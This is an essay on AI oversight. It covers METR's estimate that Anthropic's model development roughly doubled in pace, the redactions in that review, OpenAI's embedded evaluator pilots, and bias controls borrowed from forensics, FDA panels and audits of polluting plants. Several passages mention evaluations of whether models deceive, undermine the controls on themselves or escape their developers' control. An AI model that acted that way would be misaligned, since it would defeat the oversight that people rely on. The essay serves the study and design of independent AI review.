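METR next investigated how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, a question it had said Anthropic missed. Its team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

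METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding that day, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was less definite, and its estimates depended considerably on the method.

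| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a standard index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models.

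Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

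### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic uses a twofold speedup in progress as an early warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the company's safety policy as setting a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

On the same day as its main assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

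*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

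Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a description of its central estimate, but it placed the company on the safe side of its own threshold without mentioning the uncertainty. Readers of the public version could not have noticed the omission. METR noticed it because it had the private version, which is a good reason to give reviewers unredacted documents.

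Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's view. The company wrote in its stock offering filing, in the first week of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material, went further and wrote in her own name that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The filing only weakly confirms METR's finding, because METR's team had spent the previous eleven weeks at Anthropic and the two organisations had used much of the same data.

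METR clearly did not defer to the risk report on this point, but it is harder to say whether it resisted the mission narrative. Amodei had written in September that AI was drastically speeding up the development of its successors, so METR's finding contradicts the cautious wording of the August report but supports the chief executive's account of why time is short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that "we are running out of time." He says the estimate fits what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying, and reports that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

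The simplest explanation is that Amodei was right and METR reached the same conclusion from test scores and interviews, not from his essay. Still, the analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's staff had to weigh them. A team that already expected rapid acceleration might give more weight to 1.9 than a team of sceptics, who might prefer 1.4. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the figure to be about two, which suggests that some disagreed even after seeing the same evidence.

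### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's published text. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic removed. Its findings did depend on removed material, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

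METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step, how METR got from ambiguous evidence to a figure of about two.

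Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a version of the argument about less careful rivals, applied to what the public may read. The reason may well be genuine, because if METR's evidence revealed how Anthropic had doubled its pace, publishing it could help others do the same. But any company would want to keep such information from its competitors, whether or not it worried about safety, and a reader can't tell the two motives apart. In October, Anthropic acknowledged both kinds of reason in general terms, writing that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

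An earlier review shows that a developer can have a strong legal right to redact without redacting heavily. On October 20, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short assessment of a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. According to the review, the company removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but altered none of the conclusions. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access METR has since received.

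*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the newer arrangement. METR therefore has firmer rights to publish, but the public saw less of the important evidence in its most thorough assessment, probably because deeper access exposes more confidential information. If so, redactions will tend to increase as evaluators see more, and readers will have to take more on trust.

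Redaction on this scale has not been typical. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its current arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

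Anthropic does pay one of its other evaluators, Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that it need not depend on Anthropic's fees, but a billion-dollar investment in evaluating AI companies gives it a reason to keep them as clients.

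OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots involving four organisations, introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations differ a good deal in what they can do.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and that it may publicly explain the limits of its work. It plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

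METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

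Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed published terms. The table compares them with the terms of METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks, ending October 29 | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
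| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | METR saw data on their performance but had no unrestricted access to them | Transluce can use at least one but may not publish results about it |
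| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet outsiders who will see its secrets, but this also lets OpenAI decide who is too conflicted to review it. The FDA does not let a drug's sponsor make that decision.

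If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or take its concerns to the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over the company but is not outside it, will also receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI keeps out of the public report.

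The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise while a company uses it internally, often long before release. By that reasoning, Transluce will be unable to tell the public about the models that most need watching.

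OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually make people wait before moving between a reviewer and the company it reviewed. They guard against reviewers being influenced by the hope of a later job, which the FDA's disclosure form doesn't cover.

### The access that Altman promised

On September 12, after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge from Anthropic, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

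Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

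OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true even if the pilots fall short of the promise. Mowshowitz, one of the sharper critics, still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to let anyone in.

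The rules on conversations may matter more than the missing Slack account. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with doubts about a model has little reason to raise them if OpenAI will learn of the conversation first. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

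One advantage of narrow access is that assessors meet few employees and so have fewer chances to befriend them. But OpenAI approves those employees in advance, and a company would naturally choose people who explain its work well and believe in it. Assessors could therefore hear mostly the mission narrative even if they befriend no one.

Apollo's position shows the pressure on evaluators. On September 29 it argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access employees have. Seven weeks later it accepted much less, for work described in its title as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Apollo may reasonably have decided that some access was better than none and that the first pilot would lead to a fuller one. An organisation with no legal right of access can do little else. Apollo will have to weigh future access again when it writes its reports, because OpenAI will also decide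 whether there is a second pilot.

### Who chose the questions

METR's reviews have mostly started from a claim that Anthropic had already made. Anthropic decided to include a section on automated research in its report, and METR judged whether the section was convincing. OpenAI has been more explicit about what it wants from reviewers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. The November pilots focus on alignment and safeguards, and OpenAI describes them as a complement to its own safety cases.

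A reviewer can assess one question strictly without asking whether it is the right question. METR's main conclusions about Anthropic concern how likely a catastrophe is, or how close the company has come to a warning sign, so they mostly bear on p, the probability of harm in the approval threshold. But a mission narrative can influence judgments largely through estimates of the benefit B and the added harm H, and METR tested neither in its objections to a staff survey. A reader could accept everything METR wrote in May and still rely on Anthropic's own claims about B and H.

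Reviewers have nevertheless asked broader questions than developers did. METR rejected the idea that only full automation of research matters, then spent eleven weeks measuring the acceleration that Anthropic's argument had left out. It also chose its own subject for the assessment of four companies, so developers did not script this work.

The disagreements are stronger evidence about a reviewer's independence than the agreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent reviewer rejects a company's supporting argument half the time and a deferential one does so a tenth of the time. One rejection, like the one in May, then multiplies the odds that the reviewer is independent by five. METR also agreed in both sabotage reviews, in May and in November, that the risk was low. If an independent reviewer would agree 90% of the time and a deferential one always would, four such agreements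 would lower the odds by only about a third. Starting from even odds, one rejection and four agreements would leave a 77% chance that the reviewer is independent.

That calculation tests only for crude deference. It can't detect a reviewer who argues hard with Anthropic about evidence because both believe that AI is about to transform the world. METR's record also doesn't cover other evaluators, and it comes from a case in which METR chose to publish its disagreements and the company chose to allow it.

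Nobody has yet checked these reviews against outcomes, and their main conclusions are nearly impossible to check. A model with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe would still cause none 97% of the time, so a year without one can't show that METR was right to call the risk very low. The claims about speed are easier to check. Scores from later models will show whether the acceleration METR estimated was real or came partly from the way it analysed the data. A second team could also estimate the pace from the same unredacted evidence, without knowing METR's answer, if Anthropic agreed to give it access.

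## Controlling what reviewers see and when they judge

If a second team estimated Anthropic's pace of research without knowing METR's figure, its estimate could not be biased towards that figure. Forensic scientists have built detailed procedures on this principle because fingerprint examiners, like AI reviewers, often judge ambiguous evidence while other people tell them what it ought to show.

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly said they were 100% certain that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe how the mistake could have developed. A computer search had ranked Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first studying each one alone. They knew he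 was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. An official inquiry found that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, had contributed to the error.

### Sequential unmasking

Sequential unmasking gives reviewers the evidence first and the background story only after they record an initial judgment. A group of scientists proposed it for DNA evidence in 2008, and Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) set out a stricter version in *Context Management Toolbox*.

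The examiner should never see information that is irrelevant to her task, such as a suspect's confession. A case manager, who handles the file but doesn't examine the evidence, can keep it from her. She does need some information that could bias her, such as the suspect's fingerprint, and she receives it as late as possible. Before seeing the suspect's print, she studies the print from the scene, writes down its features and notes how confident she is about each.

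The 2008 version let the examiner revise her first analysis as much as she liked, provided she documented the changes. Dror and colleagues point out that a record makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting her add features but not delete them. Alternatively, she could freely revise a judgment she had marked as tentative, but changing a confident one would trigger a review by a second examiner who doesn't know her view. If she marks much of the evidence as uncertain, several examiners should assess it separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

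A later version ranks information by how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how objective it is and how relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give a confession the maximum score of 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance. They give knowledge of which side hired the examiner 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance. A reviewer deciding whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would probably give a mission narrative similar scores.

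Studies have repeatedly shown that background information sways forensic examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice contradicted themselves 10% of the time without any such information.

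*Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of 403 examiners in 21 countries, found that most believed they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing.

There is much less evidence that sequential unmasking makes examiners more accurate. Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet to help laboratories adopt it, and CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, was still looking for laboratories to try it out. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a related protocol for bloodstain evidence, which a forensic agency in New Zealand designed to disrupt existing work as little as possible. This suggests the method is practical, but doesn't show that it reduces errors. The best experimental support for the ordering comes from outside forensics. In the bargaining experiment, students who read the case file before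 learning their side made much less lopsided predictions. Nobody has tried the method with AI safety reviewers.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Some forensic scientists object that background information makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by the psychologist William Thompson, who modelled how examiners decide. Photographs of a murder victim have no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, but they may make an examiner more willing to declare a match. Thompson showed that even a small shift of this kind can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

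The same arithmetic applies to an AI test. In an invented example, safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who refuses every model that scores above 1 will approve 16% of the dangerous ones. If the developer's story leads her to raise her cut-off to 1.5, she will approve 31% of them. She will also refuse fewer safe models, 7% instead of 16%, so the new cut-off isn't necessarily a mistake, but she should choose it for reasons she could have given before she saw the score.

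The FDA treats the criteria for success as part of a drug trial's design, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The first approach in the guidance is to calibrate those criteria to the type I error rate, so that a drug that doesn't work would rarely pass. An AI reviewer could similarly set her own criteria by running a test on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous and counting how many pass.

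A reviewer needs to choose the method of measurement in advance, as well as the threshold. Anthropic had set its early-warning threshold before METR measured the pace of Anthropic's research, but METR's analyses of the same test scores gave results on both sides of it. A reviewer who was free to choose among those analyses afterwards could have concluded either that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't.

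A test may also reveal an unforeseen danger, and the reviewer would then be foolish to keep her old standard. She can change it if she writes down what she learned and publishes both versions. This would probably make her harder to sway, but no experiment on AI safety reviewers has measured by how much.

### Reanalysing the raw data

FDA staff analyse a sponsor's trial data themselves, and panel members tend to vote in line with their view. Newham and Midjord (2021) found in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* that members were about 18 percentage points more likely to vote for a drug when the staff's assessment was favourable than when it was neutral, and about 14 points less likely when it was unfavourable. The staff may have persuaded the members, or both may have seen the same strengths and weaknesses in the data.

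For an AI model, the raw data are the test transcripts, the logs of what the model did and the individual answers to any staff survey. Summaries can hide choices that matter, such as how Anthropic counted the missing answer in its staff survey.

Reanalysing the developer's data protects a reviewer from a flattering description of the tests, but not from a flattering choice of tests, because she can't reanalyse an experiment the developer never ran. She also has to do the reanalysis separately from the developer, which FDA staff did not do when they reviewed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

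AI reviewers could also borrow the evidence line-up from fingerprint laboratories. The examiner compares the print from the scene with several others, including some known not to match, without knowing which is the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate this as less biasing than showing her the suspect's print alone, partly because it makes examiners more cautious. A coordinator could mix a new model's transcripts with those of older models from several companies, remove the names and ask reviewers to score them all. A reviewer might still recognise a model by its style, so the coordinator should ask her afterwards to guess which model was which.

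### How the FDA changed its votes

Reviewers who work in a group can also influence one another. Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one at a time, usually in seating order, and each explained their vote before the next person spoke. When a panel voted on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the chairman called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

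The FDA switched to simultaneous voting in August 2007. Members now usually press a button at the same time, then say how they voted and why after the vote closes. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that simultaneous voting avoids "momentum", where early votes may influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. The agency thought the risk might be greater in front of "a passionate public and participatory audience", such as the families who came to support eteplirsen. It rejected secret ballots because the public should know what each expert thinks. It also recommended avoiding leading questions, having members settle what a question means before they vote, and including the questions in the briefing materials where possible.

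Newham and Midjord used the change to estimate how often members had followed the herd. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members voted unanimously on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. The panels may have faced harder questions later, so this drop alone doesn't prove herding. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member forms a private opinion, some members vote on that opinion alone, and others also consider the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how members vote when they can't hear one another, and the order of votes under the old system helped them estimate how many members took account of others' votes.

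They concluded that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which a member voted differently from how she would have voted alone. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own opinion or were too evenly split to outweigh it. With about 13 votes on each question, 9% is roughly one vote per question, which could have decided the 7–6 vote on eteplirsen if the panel had still been voting in turn.

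Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%), so an AI company or regulator that brings in specialists for a single review should be especially careful to collect their views separately. Newham and Midjord also calculated that voting in turn does the most damage when each member's information is imprecise, as an AI safety reviewer's often is. These figures all depend on how well the model describes real panel members.

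*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 1,091 votes at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It argues that a member has less reason to question her colleagues before the vote if she expects to hear their votes before casting her own. After the change, members directed more of their questions to one another, quieter members spoke more, and discussions covered a wider range of topics, as measured by how widely the words in each transcript differed in meaning. The researchers attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions. After they accounted for the discussions, the remaining effect of the voting rule was too small to distinguish from chance.

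The same study has the best evidence that the decisions themselves improved.

| Drugs that the panel recommended and the FDA approved | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Later left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Had no boxed warning at approval but received one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The panels recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not become stricter. After the researchers allowed for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale, the drop in boxed warnings remained significant, but the drop in withdrawals, which was based on only 11 drugs, did not. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so the researchers had no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during that period. Simultaneous voting probably helped, but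 some of the improvement may have had other causes.

Having everyone vote at once can't undo the influence of whoever spoke first. RAPS (2013) described research by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee that found that members of a heart-device panel who spoke later were more often in the losing minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. The early speakers may have already won over most of the others.

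Written estimates before the discussion would address this. Each reviewer would submit her own probability of harm, and nobody would see the others' figures until all were in. The discussion should still take place, because *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, another analysis of FDA transcripts, found that deliberation makes panels significantly more accurate. It also found that changing the rules of deliberation doesn't always help. However, a reviewer who has committed to a number may defend it out of pride, and none of the FDA studies tested written estimates.

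### What panel members say

For *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, interviewed 30 current and former FDA advisory committee members between January and July 2024. Of these, 87% gave voting the top score of 5 for importance. The federation recommends that the FDA keep votes and eliminate sequential voting by revising its 2008 guidance, which recommends simultaneous votes but doesn't require them.

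The members' complaints may be more useful to anyone designing an AI review. According to the federation's final report, *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025), they felt they had too little time to deliberate, could not ask the FDA clarifying questions and received no training when they joined. They also disliked getting no explanation when the agency went against their vote. If simultaneous voting works largely by improving the discussion, a panel with no time for it will lose much of the benefit. The interviews show what members value but not whether their votes were right, and people who agree to be interviewed about a committee are probably more attached to it than most.

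### A six-week review

The schedule below applies these procedures to a model that a developer wants to release. Five reviewers estimate p, the probability of serious harm. A separate panel decides whether that probability is acceptable, using an approval threshold it sets in the first week, before any results arrive. A coordinator passes factual questions to the developer's engineers and removes any argument for release from their answers.

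| Week | What the reviewers receive | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and a factual description of how it works and who will use it | Which harms they will test for, by what method, and what result would count as a failure |
| 2 | Raw transcripts and logs from the developer's tests, without its summary | Their own scores, and any data that are missing |
| 3 | Access to the safeguards, so that they can try to break them | Results, hours spent, and what they didn't have time to try |
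| 4 | The developer's technical safety argument, release plan and incident record, but only after each reviewer has submitted a private estimate of p | The private estimate and their confidence in it, then every change and the reason for it |
| 5 | One another's estimates, all at once, followed by a discussion | A second estimate, which they all submit at the same moment |
| 6 | The developer's case for release, including its benefits, its urgency and what rivals may do | Any further change to p, and the new fact that justifies it |

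Suppose the panel sets the threshold at 0.5%, and the middle estimate in week 4 is 1.5%. The technical argument then describes a repair to a safeguard that the reviewers had broken. They attack the safeguard again, fail to break it, and lower the middle estimate to 0.8% in week 5, which is still above the threshold.

In week 6 the reviewers read the case for release. One cuts her estimate from 1% to 0.4%, explaining that the company obviously takes security seriously. She had marked the earlier figure as confident, so the coordinator sends the evidence to another reviewer who hasn't read the case, and her change counts only if he reaches a similar figure. The panel accepts the developer's claim that hospitals need the model to repair their software, and decides the benefit of releasing now is twice what it had assumed. The threshold rises to 1%, and the panel approves the release.

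The developer's story changed the outcome, perhaps for a good reason. But the record shows that the decision depended on a claim about hospitals, which an outsider can check, and that the model did not become any safer in week 6. If the reviewers had read everything on the first day, nobody could have told whether the decision depended on the hospital claim or on the model's safety.

No one has tested a schedule like this as a whole. The simultaneous estimates in week 5 have the most support, though that evidence comes from real panels with no control group. Experiments on other kinds of judgment support holding back the case for release. The early threshold, the private estimates and the rule about confident changes are reasonable precautions, but their effect on AI reviewers is unknown.

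Lack of time may be the biggest practical obstacle. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have reportedly given outside evaluators very short deadlines and limited access. Even a team with only one week could write down its failure criteria on the first morning, and then its estimates before anyone opened the developer's case.

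### When the developer's character matters

The main objection to limiting what reviewers see is that a developer's plans, culture and intentions can affect how dangerous its model is, so a reviewer who knew nothing about them would make a worse estimate. A company that watches for misuse and withdraws a faulty model within hours poses less risk than one that ignores complaints. If engineers are afraid to report problems, the test results may be incomplete.

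Sequential unmasking allows for this by delaying relevant information rather than excluding it. In the schedule, reviewers receive the release plan and the incident record in week 4, after they have formed a view of what the model can do. They can then judge how much difference the company's conduct makes, and they are less likely to count a good reputation twice, as a referee may do with a famous author. The coordinator can also ask the developer to turn its intentions into commitments. A reviewer can do little with "We care deeply about misuse", but she can test a promise to review flagged conversations within a day by sending suspicious requests and timing the response.

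The objection about identity is harder to answer. A reviewer will know whose model she is testing, and she has probably read the chief executive's essays. The procedure can withhold only the argument for this particular release, so it should work best against specific claims, such as how much harm a month's delay would do, and worst against a general belief that the company is on humanity's side. It also suits embedded evaluators poorly, since they hear the company's view every day at work. A second, off-site team, working from the embedded team's notes and raw data, could follow the schedule more strictly.

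Splitting the question helps with both objections. The people who decide whether release is worth the risk need to know whether the model might cure a disease, but the people who estimate the likelihood of harm don't. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar division for independent verification organisations, the licensed evaluators that several American states are planning. They say these evaluators should check a system against requirements set by someone else, and should not decide which risks call for intervention. Their findings should apply to a particular version in a particular use, never to a developer or brand. Under that last rule, a reviewer can't approve a model simply because she trusts the company that made it.

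The split has drawbacks. Estimators who never hear about the benefits may spend weeks on a danger that would not affect the decision, and the deciding panel may misread a probability it did not help produce. The two groups should therefore meet, but only after the estimates are final. The panel also remains exposed to the mission narrative, because it can't weigh the benefits of a release without hearing the developer's account of them.

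## Choosing, paying and protecting reviewers

A careful review procedure does little good if the developer can replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one. The strongest test of how to prevent this is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which factories could no longer choose or pay the people who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

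### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by a private auditor, who visits three times to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

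The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor about $900 from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

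Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of the same pollutant that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
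| Extra share of readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal compared with the colleges | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths and closed about 70% of the gap between the pollution levels auditors reported and those the colleges measured.

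About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated this estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for gross violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report.

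Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each measure contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. They had too few plants to test the measures separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Even if auditors were paid from a pool, plants that still chose their own auditors could shop for a lenient one. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before.

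Accuracy pay began a year after the other measures, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported for plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants that year.

### What carries over to AI

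Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure accurately but, under the old rules, had been choosing not to or not measuring at all. A reviewer who has absorbed a mission narrative, by contrast, believes her own report. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, paying participants for accuracy did not stop them from favouring their clients. Rewards for accuracy may therefore correct deliberate misreporting much better than sincere bias.

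The Gujarat auditors also measured something with a true value that another team could check ten days later. An AI company could arrange similar checks for tests with clear answers, for example by having a second laboratory rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House Accord. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question seems a good one given what happened in Gujarat.

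No second team can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. If a scheme paid reviewers for matching another reviewer's estimate, two reviewers who both accept a developer's account of its rivals would easily agree, even if they were wrong. Repeat checks should therefore cover measurements, and reviewers' disagreements about the overall risk should stay visible.

Honest reporting also worked in Gujarat partly because a regulator could act on it. An accurate report on an AI model has less effect if only the executives who want to release the model can act on it.

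### What evaluators and others propose

AI evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. It bars developers from controlling the organisation or finances of evaluators who review their systems, and it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

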